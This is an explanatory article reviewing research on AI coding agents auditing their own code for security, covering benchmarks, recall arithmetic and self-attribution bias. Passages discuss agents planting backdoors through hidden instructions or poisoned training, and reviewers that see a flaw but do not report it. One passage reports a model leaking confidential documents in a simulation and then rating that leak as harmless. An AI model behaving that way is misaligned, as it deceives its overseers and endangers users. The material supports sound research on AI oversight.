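# Can AI coding agents be trusted to review their own code for security?

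## What does it mean for an agent to audit its own code?

A self-audit is an AI coding agent's search for security flaws in code it wrote. The agent combines a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with tools for opening and changing a software project's files, running the result and reading the error messages. It repeats these steps until the task looks finished. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 68% of more than 15,000 professional developers used such an agent daily at work, and a statement by Google that agents generate 75% of its new code. Developers also review a shrinking share of what agents write, so more depends on the agents' own checks.

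The flaws at issue are vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that an attacker can use to make a program do something it should not. A vulnerable program often works normally for everyone else. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a vulnerability that an agent wrote for Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task was to write a function that checks a password at login. In the safe version, an account without a usable password still goes through a dummy check, so that every attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version skipped the dummy check and responded immediately. The function still checked passwords, but anyone who timed the responses could work out which usernames existed, which would help them target users for phishing.

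### One change, from request to merge

Suppose a developer asks an agent for that password function. The agent reads the surrounding code, writes the function and runs the project's tests, small programs that check whether features behave as described. It then opens a pull request. GitHub, a site that hosts many software projects, defines a pull request in *About pull requests* as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch (a separate line of work) into another. Colleagues can read the changed lines, see the results of automated checks, comment, and approve or reject the change. The change becomes part of the project once somebody merges it.

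A security review can happen anywhere along this path. The reviewer looks for what an attacker could do with the code, rather than checking whether the feature works. In GitHub's own agent, Copilot, an AI review comes just before the pull request. GitHub announced that the agent now runs Copilot code review on its own changes and uses the comments to improve the patch before it tags a person. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026), the agent by default also runs the project's tests, a scan for leaked passwords and keys, and CodeQL, a static analyser (a program that searches code for flaws without running it). It tries to fix any problems these find before requesting review. In the documentation, GitHub still tells people to review the agent's work thoroughly before merging, and some projects require a second person to approve every change.

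Not every agent has a step for auditing its own code. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found that agents tend to prioritize finishing the immediate task over checking its security, and that many leave security review to the user. An agent's silence about flaws also doesn't mean it has audited the code. Sun and colleagues looked at cases where an agent had written a known memory flaw into a C or C++ project. GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never warned of the flaw in their closing messages, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of cases. When the researchers asked the same three agents whether the code contained bugs, they named the flaw in about two-thirds of cases or more. A review therefore has to be an explicit step that the agent is asked to perform.

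### How often the code is insecure to begin with

The Django function comes from SusVibes, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that Zhao and colleagues built from 186 features of open-source projects. A human programmer had once written each feature with a vulnerability that a later change fixed. The researchers removed the feature, described what it should do without mentioning security, and had agents write it again. They then ran two sets of tests on each solution, one to check that the feature worked and one to check for the old vulnerability. A solution counts as secure only if it passes both.

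Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, ran SusVibes on current models as part of a review of 628 studies. Every frontier model tested produced working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports an intermediate result for a somewhat older model.

Other benchmarks give very different rates of code that both works and is secure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) has 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities, and it favours hard cases with large fixes in large projects. The best of the six agents tested, running Claude Fable 5, wrote working and secure code on 25.1% of the tasks. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) includes a run of Claude Code on 48 tasks in which nearly nine in ten solutions both worked and were secure.

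| Benchmark | Model | Works (%) | Works and is secure (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0 | 11.8 | Zhao and colleagues |
| SusVibes | GPT-5.4 | 93.0 | 28.5 | *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* |
| SusVibes | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3 | 47.7 | Kadam |
| SusVibes | GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.2 | 50.1 | Kadam |
| SusVibes | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 56.5 | Kadam |
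| Last Secure Code Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1 | 24.7 | Wu and colleagues |
| 48 held-out tasks | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2 | 86.7 | *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* |

On SusVibes, 79% of working solutions from Claude 4 Sonnet were insecure, compared with 40% from Opus 5.5, a large drop even allowing for differences between the agent programs around the models. Results have also improved on BaxBench, a set of 392 tasks in which a model builds the server side of a web application and testers then attack it. In *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark, attacks succeeded on around half of the correct programs, and the best model got only 62% of programs correct, secure or not. Kadam now finds that 56 to 59% of programs from closed models are both correct and secure, compared with 40 to 52% from the leading models with downloadable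 weights.

SusVibes and the Last Secure Code Benchmark consist of places where a vulnerability is known to have occurred. Most everyday changes don't touch such security-sensitive code, so these figures don't measure the share of all AI-written changes that are insecure. They do show that, in security-sensitive code, passing the functional tests is little evidence that the code is secure.

Asking an agent for secure code doesn't reliably produce it. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every task, asking for an implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by about one point. On the 48 easier tasks, a security instruction raised Sonnet 5.5's score only from 86.7% to 87.9%, because some of the more careful code no longer worked.

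How often agents write secure code also depends on the kind of flaw. When Wu and colleagues tested six agents, about a third of solutions were secure if security required a local check, such as making sure that data fits into the memory set aside for it. Only 0.7% were secure if the code had to withhold information that a user should not see, and nobody had written down which information that was. Like the agent that wrote the code, a reviewer that sees only the code does not know what to withhold.

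### Who does the reviewing

The research on AI review covers four arrangements, and they differ in what the reviewer has in common with the author.

In same-session review, the model checks its code in the same conversation where it wrote it. Sun and colleagues continued the finished conversation with "Review the implementation you just wrote" and a question about bugs. In fresh-session review, the same model gets the code in a new conversation, without the history. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave 89 flawed programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. Same-session and fresh-session review are both forms of self-review. In cross-model review, a different model checks the code, and in human review, a person does.

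| Arrangement | Conversation | Weights | Training data | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-session review | shared | shared | shared | shared, including the original task |
| Fresh-session review | separate | shared | shared | shared as far as training instilled them |
| Cross-model review | separate | different | probably much overlap | may differ |
| Human review | separate, unless the person reads the log | none | some overlap, through public code and textbooks | the person's own |

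The conversation in which an agent wrote its code can both help and hinder a review in the same session. It includes the request, the files the agent looked at and the reasons for its choices, all of which can help a reviewer understand the code. But it also includes the reasoning that led to the flaw, so the reviewer starts with a justification for the flawed code in view. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents why they had written the vulnerable code as they did, in at least three in four answers the agents pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project, which had the same weakness.

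Weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how a model responds to any input. A new session uses the same weights, so any gap in what the model can recognise remains. A different model has different weights, and there is some reason to think this matters. When Wu and colleagues tested six models on 450 tasks, the best single model wrote working, secure code for 113 of them, while at least one of the six did so for 198. But those tests measured how well models write code, and a model that avoids a flaw in its own code may not spot it in someone else's.

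"Goals" here means the results that the model's instructions and training push it towards. An agent told to deliver a feature has a reason to finish, and it still has that task if it reviews the code in the same session. A fresh session can give it the task of finding flaws instead, but any goals that came from training will remain.

Products do not always fit into one row. For example, Copilot's review of its own changes is self-review in the strict sense only when the same model writes and reviews them.

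### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a program has 10 vulnerabilities, and a reviewer reports 12 problems, of which 7 are real and 5 are false alarms. The reviewer's recall, the share of real flaws it found, is 7 out of 10, or 70%. Its precision, the share of its reports that are real, is 7 out of 12, or about 58%. Low precision wastes people's time and may lead them to ignore the reviewer, while low recall leaves vulnerabilities in the program, three in this example.

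A clean report, meaning one with no findings, can be wrong only if the reviewer missed a vulnerability, so the number to ask for is recall, the share of vulnerabilities the reviewer catches. Suppose 40 of 100 working changes have one vulnerability each, roughly the rate of Opus 5.5 on SusVibes. A reviewer with 70% recall and no false alarms would catch 28 of the 40 and pass the other 12 along with the 60 sound changes, so 12 of its 72 clean reports, or one in six, would be wrong. If it also wrongly flagged a fifth of the sound changes, 12 of 60 clean reports would be wrong, or one in five, which is not much worse. With 90% recall and no false alarms, only 4 of 64 would be wrong, or one in sixteen.

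In general, if *b* is the share of changes with a vulnerability, *r* the recall and *f* the share of sound changes that the reviewer flags, then the share of clean reports that are wrong is

*b*(1 − *r*) / [*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)].

The share of changes that are vulnerable, *b*, affects how often a clean report is wrong as much as anything about the reviewer does. If 5 in 100 changes are vulnerable and the reviewer has 70% recall, fewer than 2% of clean reports would be wrong, even though the reviewer is no better than before.

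Recall is also easy to inflate. A reviewer that calls all code vulnerable never misses a vulnerable program, and an experiment that includes only vulnerable code cannot reveal its false alarms. Blain and Noiseux used only vulnerable programs. One model, Mistral Large, recognised 17 out of 17, but the results don't show whether it could distinguish vulnerable code from safe code or would have flagged any program. Sun and colleagues also used only vulnerable code, but they gave credit only when the agent named the specific bug rather than giving a vague warning.

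An agent can list many possible weaknesses and still miss the real one. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the agent had to name, before writing any code, the categories of weakness a task might involve. It named 7.2 per task on average, when the true average was 1.1, and only around 10% of those it named were correct. It identified 67% of the true categories on tasks it went on to solve securely, and 56% on tasks where its code worked but was insecure.

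### Honest mistakes and planted flaws

The discussion so far covers only accidental flaws, where the code's author meant to write sound code and the reviewer has no reason to hide what it sees. Researchers can measure recall on such flaws by collecting examples from ordinary work and counting how many the reviewer reports. Blain and Noiseux study only everyday code written without adversarial intent, and Sun and colleagues exclude attackers who plant vulnerable code to steer an agent.

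A backdoor, by contrast, is a hidden way in or a hidden harmful behaviour that somebody put into the code on purpose. An agent might write one because an outsider hid instructions in a file it reads, because someone tampered with the model's training data, or because training gave the model aims that a backdoor would serve. A fresh session that shows the model only the code may exclude the hidden instructions, since they were part of the earlier conversation. But the effects of tampered data and any unwanted aims are in the model's weights, so they remain in a fresh session with the same model.

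Recall measured on honest mistakes does not carry over to flaws planted deliberately. The author can choose a flaw that reviewers tend to overlook, and a reviewer with the same aims as the author could find it and not report it. No one knows how often agents write backdoors, so we can't assign a value to *b* in the calculation above. To test how well reviewers catch planted flaws, researchers have to plant some in code and use reviewers that may have a reason not to report them.

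## How often does a model find the vulnerabilities it wrote itself?

A capable model that reviews its own vulnerable code recognises the flaw in roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of cases. That range comes from two 2026 experiments, one on review in a fresh session and one on review in the same session. Both used only vulnerable code. A third experiment also included safe code, but it tested older and smaller models, which did very badly.

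### A flaw with a mathematical proof

Blain and Noiseux worked with flaws they could prove. Their standard example is a line of C that reserves memory for a list of *n* whole numbers, each 4 bytes long. In a 32-bit program, the size has to fit into 32 bits, so it can't exceed 2³² − 1, or 4,294,967,295 bytes. A larger result wraps round to zero and counts up again.

Suppose *n* = 2³⁰ + 1, a little over a billion. The program needs

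4 × (2³⁰ + 1) = 2³² + 4 bytes,

which wraps round to 4. It therefore reserves room for one number and then writes more than a billion. Everything after the first number lands in memory that the program uses for something else, which can cause a crash or let an attacker change what the program does. One extra line that rejects any *n* above (2³² − 1)/4 prevents this. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the flaw, since they would need a list of over a billion numbers.

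Blain and Noiseux looked for such flaws with their own static analyser, COBALT. It first searches for suspicious patterns, such as code that reserves memory using a size from an unguarded multiplication. It then writes the condition for failure as a formula, here 4*n* < *n* in 32-bit arithmetic, and passes it to Z3, a solver that looks for values that make a formula true. If Z3 returns a value such as 2³⁰ + 1, that value proves the multiplication can overflow. COBALT has no formula yet for some patterns and reports those without proof.

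In the main study, Blain and Noiseux gave each of seven models 500 programming requests, which produced 3,500 programs. The requests covered memory, integer arithmetic, logins, cryptography and the handling of user input. COBALT flagged 55.8% of the programs, or about 1,950, but only 1,055 findings came with a proof from Z3. The share flagged ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. It was 87% for integer arithmetic and 25% for cryptography. Blain and Noiseux attacked seven of the flawed programs, and six of the attacks worked.

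A proof from Z3 is stronger evidence than a matching pattern, but it shows only that some value of *n* breaks the calculation under 32-bit rules, not that an attack is possible. On a 64-bit machine, the same line of C normally calculates the size in 64 bits, so 2³² + 4 fits. The attacker also needs some way to choose *n*.

### Recognising 70 flaws out of 89

The self-review test used an earlier, smaller set of 50 requests and five models. COBALT had proved a flaw in 90 of the resulting 250 programs. One review failed for technical reasons. In the other 89, the models recognised 70 programs as vulnerable (78.7%).

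Blain and Noiseux contrast this figure with the 55.8% of programs that COBALT flagged, but the two percentages come from different sets of programs and measure different things. The smaller set shows the gap between writing and reviewing more clearly. In that set, telling the models to write secure code and guard against overflow lowered the share of flagged programs only from 64.8% to 60.8% and left the memory flaws essentially unchanged. Yet when the models reviewed their finished programs, they called most of the flawed ones vulnerable.

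The models also did far better than conventional tools. Six static analysers together missed 88 of the 90 proved flaws (97.8%), and CodeQL, which GitHub's agent uses, missed all 90. The two hits were accidental, because a tool had flagged an unrelated risky text function in the same program. These analysers look for known patterns or follow data through the program, and neither method shows that a multiplication can overflow.

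However, the test set consists of flaws that COBALT can prove, so it will favour COBALT over its competitors, and Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes COBALT. The choice of flaws also limits how far the 78.7% generalises. Most of them are in short C programs, and an unguarded multiplication is a textbook mistake that a reviewer can see on a single line. A missing permission check in a large web application is much harder to spot.

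The sample is also small. The 95% confidence interval is about 82% to 100% for Mistral Large, which recognised 17 of 17, and about 44% to 84% for GPT-4o, which recognised 12 of 18. All five models answered the same 50 requests, so the same few mistakes probably recur in many of the 89 programs. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and asking a model for a security review already suggests to it that there is something to find.

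The results also depend on what counts as recognising a flaw. Blain and Noiseux counted programs that the model identified as vulnerable, but they don't say whether it had to name the overflow. *Beyond True or False* (2026) is stricter. It uses vulnerabilities from real projects and counts a correct verdict as a miss if the reasoning doesn't match the actual flaw. Fewer than 30% of model responses reasoned correctly about both a vulnerable piece of code and its repaired version.

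### Current models, asked in the same session

Sun and colleagues tested newer models and counted only answers that named the specific flaw. The agents had to fill in a missing part of a function in one of five open-source C and C++ projects, such as the video software FFmpeg. Each missing part was at the site of a known memory flaw, and similar code elsewhere in the project had the same weakness. The researchers then ran the program on an input known to trigger the flaw. If it crashed, they asked the agent to review the code and judged the answers by hand.

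| Model | Session | Flaws recognised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | fresh | 17 of 17 (100%) | Blain and Noiseux |
| Llama 3.3 70B | fresh | 14 of 17 (82%) | Blain and Noiseux |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | fresh | 14 of 18 (78%) | Blain and Noiseux |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | fresh | 13 of 19 (68%) | Blain and Noiseux |
| GPT-4o | fresh | 12 of 18 (67%) | Blain and Noiseux |
| GPT-6 Astra | same | 75.8% | Sun and colleagues |
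| GLM 5.3 | same | 69.7% | Sun and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | same | 64.2% | Sun and colleagues |

Each model in the second experiment could contribute at most 60 programs, and the percentages for GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 are consistent with 33 programs each. If each did contribute 33, their results differ by only two programs, which is too small a difference to rank one above the other.

The later test in the table was harder, with large projects and stricter marking, so the table also doesn't show that self-review has stopped improving. Models are also hard to compare on their own flaws, because a model that writes more secure code leaves harder flaws for its reviewer. If one model writes a flaw into 50 of 100 programs and recognises 80% of them, it leaves 10 flawed programs behind. Another that writes a flaw into 10 of 100 and recognises 60% leaves only 4, despite its lower recall.

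### Would they have flagged safe code too?

Neither experiment can show how often the reviewer flags safe code, and without that rate we can't use the recall figures to work out how often a clean report is wrong. Suppose again that 40 of 100 changes are vulnerable and that the reviewer has the 78.7% recall Blain and Noiseux measured. If it never flags safe code, about 12% of its clean reports are wrong. If it flags safe code as often as vulnerable code, 40% of them are wrong, the same share as without any review.

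High false-alarm rates can occur with this kind of flaw. *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a system of several language models that found all 132 vulnerable programs in a test set but also flagged 90% of the safe programs in the integer-overflow category. In one of these safe programs, the system flagged a calculation even though the code correctly checked the size first. It had learned to detect the dangerous operation but not to recognise when a check made it safe.

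Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol as a reviewer of both safe and insecure programs written by six other models. All the programs worked, and security tests had established which were insecure. At a false-alarm rate of 12%, GPT-5.6 Sol flagged only 21% of the insecure programs, compared with 18% for a group of static analysers. If 40 of every 100 changes were vulnerable, 37% of the changes such a reviewer passed would still be vulnerable, hardly better than the 40% with no review. The detection rate is low partly because some of the security tests check limits that the programming request never mentions, so a reviewer could not have known about them. GPT-5.6 Sol was much better at locating the flaw in a program known to have one. On insecure programs where the researchers had confirmed the flaw's location, it ranked the flawed statement first 70% of the time.

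### Four older models on their own and each other's code

The test in *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2026) also included safe code. The researchers adapted 100 beginners' Python exercises to C and gave them to four open models: Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. For 89 exercises, all four models produced code that compiled, which gave 356 programs. Infer, Meta's static analyser, reported 44 vulnerabilities in them. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 39 were real.

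Each model then reviewed all 356 programs without being told who had written them. For every program, it answered four yes-or-no questions, one for each type of vulnerability that Infer had found. Several vulnerabilities of one type in the same program counted as one, which left 25 to find.

| Reviewer | Found in its own code | Found in the others' code | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 3 of 4 | 20 of 21 | 1–4% |
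| Llama 3 8B | 0 of 4 | 1 of 21 | almost never answered yes |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 of 6 | 4 of 19 | 0–33% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7 of 11 | 7 of 14 | 1–13% |

Gemma found three of the four flaws in its own code, but its published accuracy implies that it also reported flaws about 260 times where Infer had found none. Llama 3 8B reported almost no flaws and found only one of 25, yet at least 97% of its answers were correct because flaws were rare.

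Infer also misses flaws, so a few of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. But its misses can't explain hundreds of false alarms in programs this short. The models could repair many of the flaws once they had Infer's report, so their main difficulty was noticing the flaws.

Together, the models found 11 of 25 flaws (44%) in their own code and 32 of 75 (43%) in one another's. Dolcetti and colleagues also tested for self-preference by asking the models whether a program solved its exercise, and found none there either. But a model that gives nearly the same answer to every question can't show a preference for anyone's code. The models also weren't told which programs were theirs, so the experiment does not test for self-attribution bias, the tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears as one's own earlier output.

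These four models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. An earlier study, *How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents* (Gong, Gong and colleagues, 2024), shows how fast results were changing even then. It tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could tell if Python programs had a particular weakness. GPT-4 was right about 90 of the 121 programs it had written itself. Answering "vulnerable" every time would have been right about 91. Across code from four models, the published error counts imply that GPT-3.5 recognised at most about a third of the vulnerable programs and GPT-4 at most 71%.

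### Why a model can recognise a flaw it has just written

A model can know that a line is dangerous and write it anyway. Rahman and colleagues' explanation is that the model's security knowledge is present but inactive while it writes. Their example is a function that stores a user's password. A model may scramble the password with a standard method but leave out the salt, a random addition that makes stolen passwords harder to recover. The function works and passes its tests, but a capable model asked to review it points out that the salt is missing.

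A language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from the likely continuations of the request and the code so far. If the request doesn't mention security, the likely continuation is whatever programmers usually write. Blain and Noiseux suggest that all their models left out the overflow check because most C code on the internet does too, but they did not test that explanation. A model reviewing code, however, is given the finished program and asked about its security.

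Rahman and colleagues devised a way to measure the effect of that instruction. They show a model a finished program, with the comments removed, and ask it to revise the program for security. Separately, they ask it to revise the same program for readability and style. In both cases the model should leave the code unchanged if nothing needs fixing. The researchers don't let it write an answer. They calculate how likely it would be to copy each token of the existing program, and compare the two results:

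audit pressure = log(probability of copying under style review) − log(probability of copying under security review).

High audit pressure means that the model would keep the token in a style review but change it in a security review. In one program, a line passed user input to Python's `eval` function, which runs any text as code. For one token in that line, the probability of copying was 51% under the style review and less than 1% under the security review. Using natural logarithms, the audit pressure is at least log(0.51/0.01), or about 3.9. The model's most likely alternative, at 74%, was the start of a safer way to read the text.

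The researchers then had 11 open models apply this measure to insecure programs they had written. The vulnerable statement ranked first in 51% of 3,910 programs, compared with 9% for a random choice. The statement the model had been most uncertain about while writing was the vulnerable one in only 6% of programs, which is below chance. So the models wrote most of these flaws with little uncertainty, but the same models could often identify the flaw when given a different instruction.

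This is good evidence for the explanation, though it covers only some kinds of flaw. Rahman and colleagues used static analysers to decide which statement was vulnerable, and these tend to overlook missing checks. The test also began with programs already known to be insecure. Some small models had little knowledge to activate. When Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B used the measure to choose among its own programs for a task, it picked a secure one 50% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice.

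Having a model write a program again is no substitute for reviewing it. Rahman and colleagues had each open model write six versions of every program, three at each of two randomness settings. For 86% of the insecure programs that worked, every other working version from the same model and setting was also insecure.

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts when similar code elsewhere in the project was safe, and in 42% of attempts at the same task when that code was unsafe. The model evidently can write the safe version, but it often follows an unsafe example in the project.

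In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) more directly measured the gap between what models know about secure coding and what they do. They turned 456 published rules for secure coding into 6,382 questions with fixed answers, then had the models write programs and tested those programs with attacks. Models scored far above chance on the questions, and those that scored higher also tended to write more secure code. But overall, they were much better at answering questions about the rules than at applying them. Some programs did not apply the relevant rule at all, and a reminder during review may expose that kind of flaw. Others generally followed the rule but still left the attack open, for instance because a check was incomplete or in the wrong place. A reviewer that only looks for the presence of a check would pass these programs.

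## Does a model judge its own code more leniently?

A model judges its own code more leniently when the code appears in the conversation as its own earlier work. Researchers have found little leniency when a new conversation presents the same code without naming an author. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters where the code appears. This bias differs from an inability to recognise flaws, because a biased reviewer can reject a patch in one conversation and approve the identical patch in another.

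### The same patch in three places

Khullar and colleagues had ten models write patches (changes to existing code) and rate them, and varied where the patch appeared in the conversation. In the same-turn format, the user asks for a patch and a rating together, and the model gives both in one reply. In the next-turn format, the patch is in the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the neutral format, the user starts a new conversation with a message that contains the patch and doesn't say who wrote it.

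A developer who tells an agent to check the code it just wrote is using the next-turn format, as Sun and colleagues did when they asked agents about memory flaws. Reviewing the code in a fresh session corresponds to the neutral format.

Khullar and colleagues used one set of patches to test how well the models judged correctness. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source projects. They chose problems that an older Llama model had failed to solve, so that the set would include plausible but wrong patches. The models rated each patch on a scale up to 10, and the researchers used the benchmark's tests to determine whether it was correct.

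Another set tested how well the models judged security. The researchers added comments to the project files to request insecure code, such as database queries that an attacker could manipulate. They kept only patches in which the model had complied, so every patch had a known security flaw. The models rated the risk and said whether they would approve the pull request.

### Wrong patches gain the most

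Khullar and colleagues measured the correctness ratings by AUROC, the probability that a reviewer rates a randomly chosen correct patch above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC was 0.99 in the neutral format, where the model rates the patch in a new conversation, but fell to 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same turn, where the model rates the patch as soon as it has written it. So, given a correct and an incorrect patch, the model rates the incorrect one higher about 1 time in 100 in a new conversation and about 11 times in 100 in the same turn.

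The ratings of incorrect patches rose more than those of correct ones, and a developer can't undo that by raising the pass mark. A higher pass mark would have fixed the problem if the models had added a point to every rating, which would have left the AUROC unchanged.

These figures seem to come from a single reviewer model. Khullar and colleagues call it GPT-5 in one place and Claude Sonnet 4 in another, so it isn't clear which model the figures describe. All the models showed the bias, but not all of them showed it on every task.

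On the insecure patches, the models gave lower risk ratings to code in their own turns and approved it more often. In one setting, approval became five times as likely, which is the largest effect that Khullar and colleagues highlight. Smaller shifts were common. In the earlier example with 40 vulnerable changes in 100, a reviewer with 90% recall and no false alarms approved 4 of the vulnerable changes. If it approved five times as many, 20 would get through, and one in four of the changes it approved would be vulnerable instead of one in sixteen.

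Some of the most extreme changes in rating came from tasks without code. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes sent confidential documents to outsiders. It rated some of these disclosures 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the neutral format and 0 when they appeared as its own actions. Equally large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the researchers had forced them to click it.

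### Position matters more than a label

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written a patch produced little of the bias. They kept the insecure patches in the neutral format and changed only the stated author, which was the model itself, another model or nobody. For any given model, the average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the 10-point scale. The ratings moved much further when the patch appeared in the model's own earlier turn with no stated author.

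Placing a patch in the reviewer's own turn is usually not enough to produce the bias either. When the researchers put one model's patches in another model's turns, as if the reviewer had written them, the bias almost vanished in the correctness test.

| Format | AUROC on the reviewer's own patches | AUROC on another model's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, new conversation | 0.99 | not given |
| Next turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
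| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

This comparison rules out the explanation that the follow-up question is just worded more gently than the neutral one. Gentler wording should raise the ratings of anyone's code, but the large shift occurred only when the model had actually written the code and the code appeared in the model's own turn.

A common way of testing reviewers also hides this leniency. Developers often collect a fixed set of patches, label them as good or bad, and run every candidate reviewer on them. Most of those patches come from people or other models, so a reviewer might score 0.99 on the set but 0.89 on the patches it writes in actual use. The developer may also set the pass mark too low. Suppose that wrong patches from other models rarely get more than 5, so the developer accepts anything rated 6 or higher. If the reviewer gives its own wrong patches an extra point or two, some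 will pass.

The pattern is less consistent outside code correctness. In simulated computer tasks, models rated actions as less risky when the actions appeared in their own turns, even though the researchers had written them in advance. But when judging the harmfulness of prewritten essays, seven of the ten models were stricter about text presented as their own.

Many current models write out hidden reasoning before they answer, and developers can set how much. Khullar and colleagues varied this amount for Claude Sonnet 4 on the insecure patches and found no consistent effect on the bias, though long reasoning did weaken it in some cases. They suggest this is because the added text makes the conversation less like the one in which the model wrote the patch.

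Labels do seem to matter for more subjective judgements. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose story elements from a list of 200 and then rate the selections. A selection labelled "your own" scored about 0.4 points higher on a 7-point scale than one labelled as another language model's work, regardless of who had made it. Most judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as someone else's. For research proposals, the "your own" label raised the overall score by only about 0.2 points out of 10 and slightly lowered the feasibility score.

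These results conflict less with the code experiment than they seem to. A shift of 0.2 points would fit easily within the half-point spread that Khullar and colleagues observed. Feasibility scores moved in the opposite direction, and feasibility is closer than originality to the question of whether code works. Chae and colleagues did not test code, so a label may still have an effect there, but it is probably small compared with the effect of position.

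### Errors that models correct only in someone else's message

An independent experiment also suggests that position has this effect. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave models questions together with a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In one version, the wrong answer was in the user's message. In the other, it was in the model's own reply, which the model then continued writing. The question and the error were identical, so a model that corrected the user's error evidently had the knowledge to correct its own.

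Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (share of errors corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message).

If a model corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of those in its own replies, its blind spot is 65% (1 − 0.28/0.80). The average blind spot across 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had smaller blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

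Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The table shows how often the 14 models reached the right answer despite the error.

| Task | Error in own reply (%) | Error in own reply, then "Wait" (%) | Error in user's message (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9 | 95.7 | 91.0 |
| School word problems | 18.3 | 79.6 | 88.1 |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0 | 50.4 | 62.0 |

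Tsui traces the gap to training data. Five collections of ordinary training conversations almost never contain words that mark a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large collections produced by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 of these words in one collection and 170 in the other. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot.

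Tsui also examined the internal activity of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Moving an error from the user's message to the model's reply shifted that activity in a consistent direction, which was similar across different sets of questions. Reversing the shift while the model processed its own error raised Llama's correction rate on the school problems from about 2% to 26%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that the position of an error itself affects whether a small model corrects it. "Wait" barely moved the activity in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

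The benchmark is mostly mathematics, with some logic and object-tracking puzzles but no code, so we can't infer from the 64.5% how many vulnerabilities a self-review would miss. Tsui's models also had to interrupt themselves without being asked, while a code reviewer is explicitly asked to look for problems. That request may have much of the effect that "Wait" had. This would fit Sun and colleagues' finding that agents seldom mentioned a memory flaw in their closing messages but usually named it when asked about bugs.

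The difference between the tasks may also explain why the two experiments had different results for reasoning models. Tsui measured whether models stop and correct themselves, which reasoning models have learned to do. Khullar and colleagues measured the leniency that remains after a model has been told to evaluate the code, and their reasoning models still gave their own work better ratings.

Most of Tsui's results are also limited to errors that the researcher or another model supplied. Tsui also took errors that three small models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and put them in a user's message. The models then corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving an error out of a weak model's own turn therefore recovers few of its real mistakes. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct many of the rest, and stronger models may recover more.

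### Leniency is not the same as self-preference

Researchers have studied a related bias, self-preference, for longer. A model shows self-preference if it favours its own text when choosing among several, or scores it higher than other authors' text of equal quality. Researchers measure this by comparing different texts, one of which may be better. Self-attribution bias is a change in a model's rating of the same text depending on where it appears in the conversation, so a difference in quality can't explain it.

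If a model recognised and favoured its own code even in a new conversation, starting one would not make its review fair. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models such as GPT-4 could to some extent pick out their own text. The better the models became at this through further training, the more they preferred their own text.

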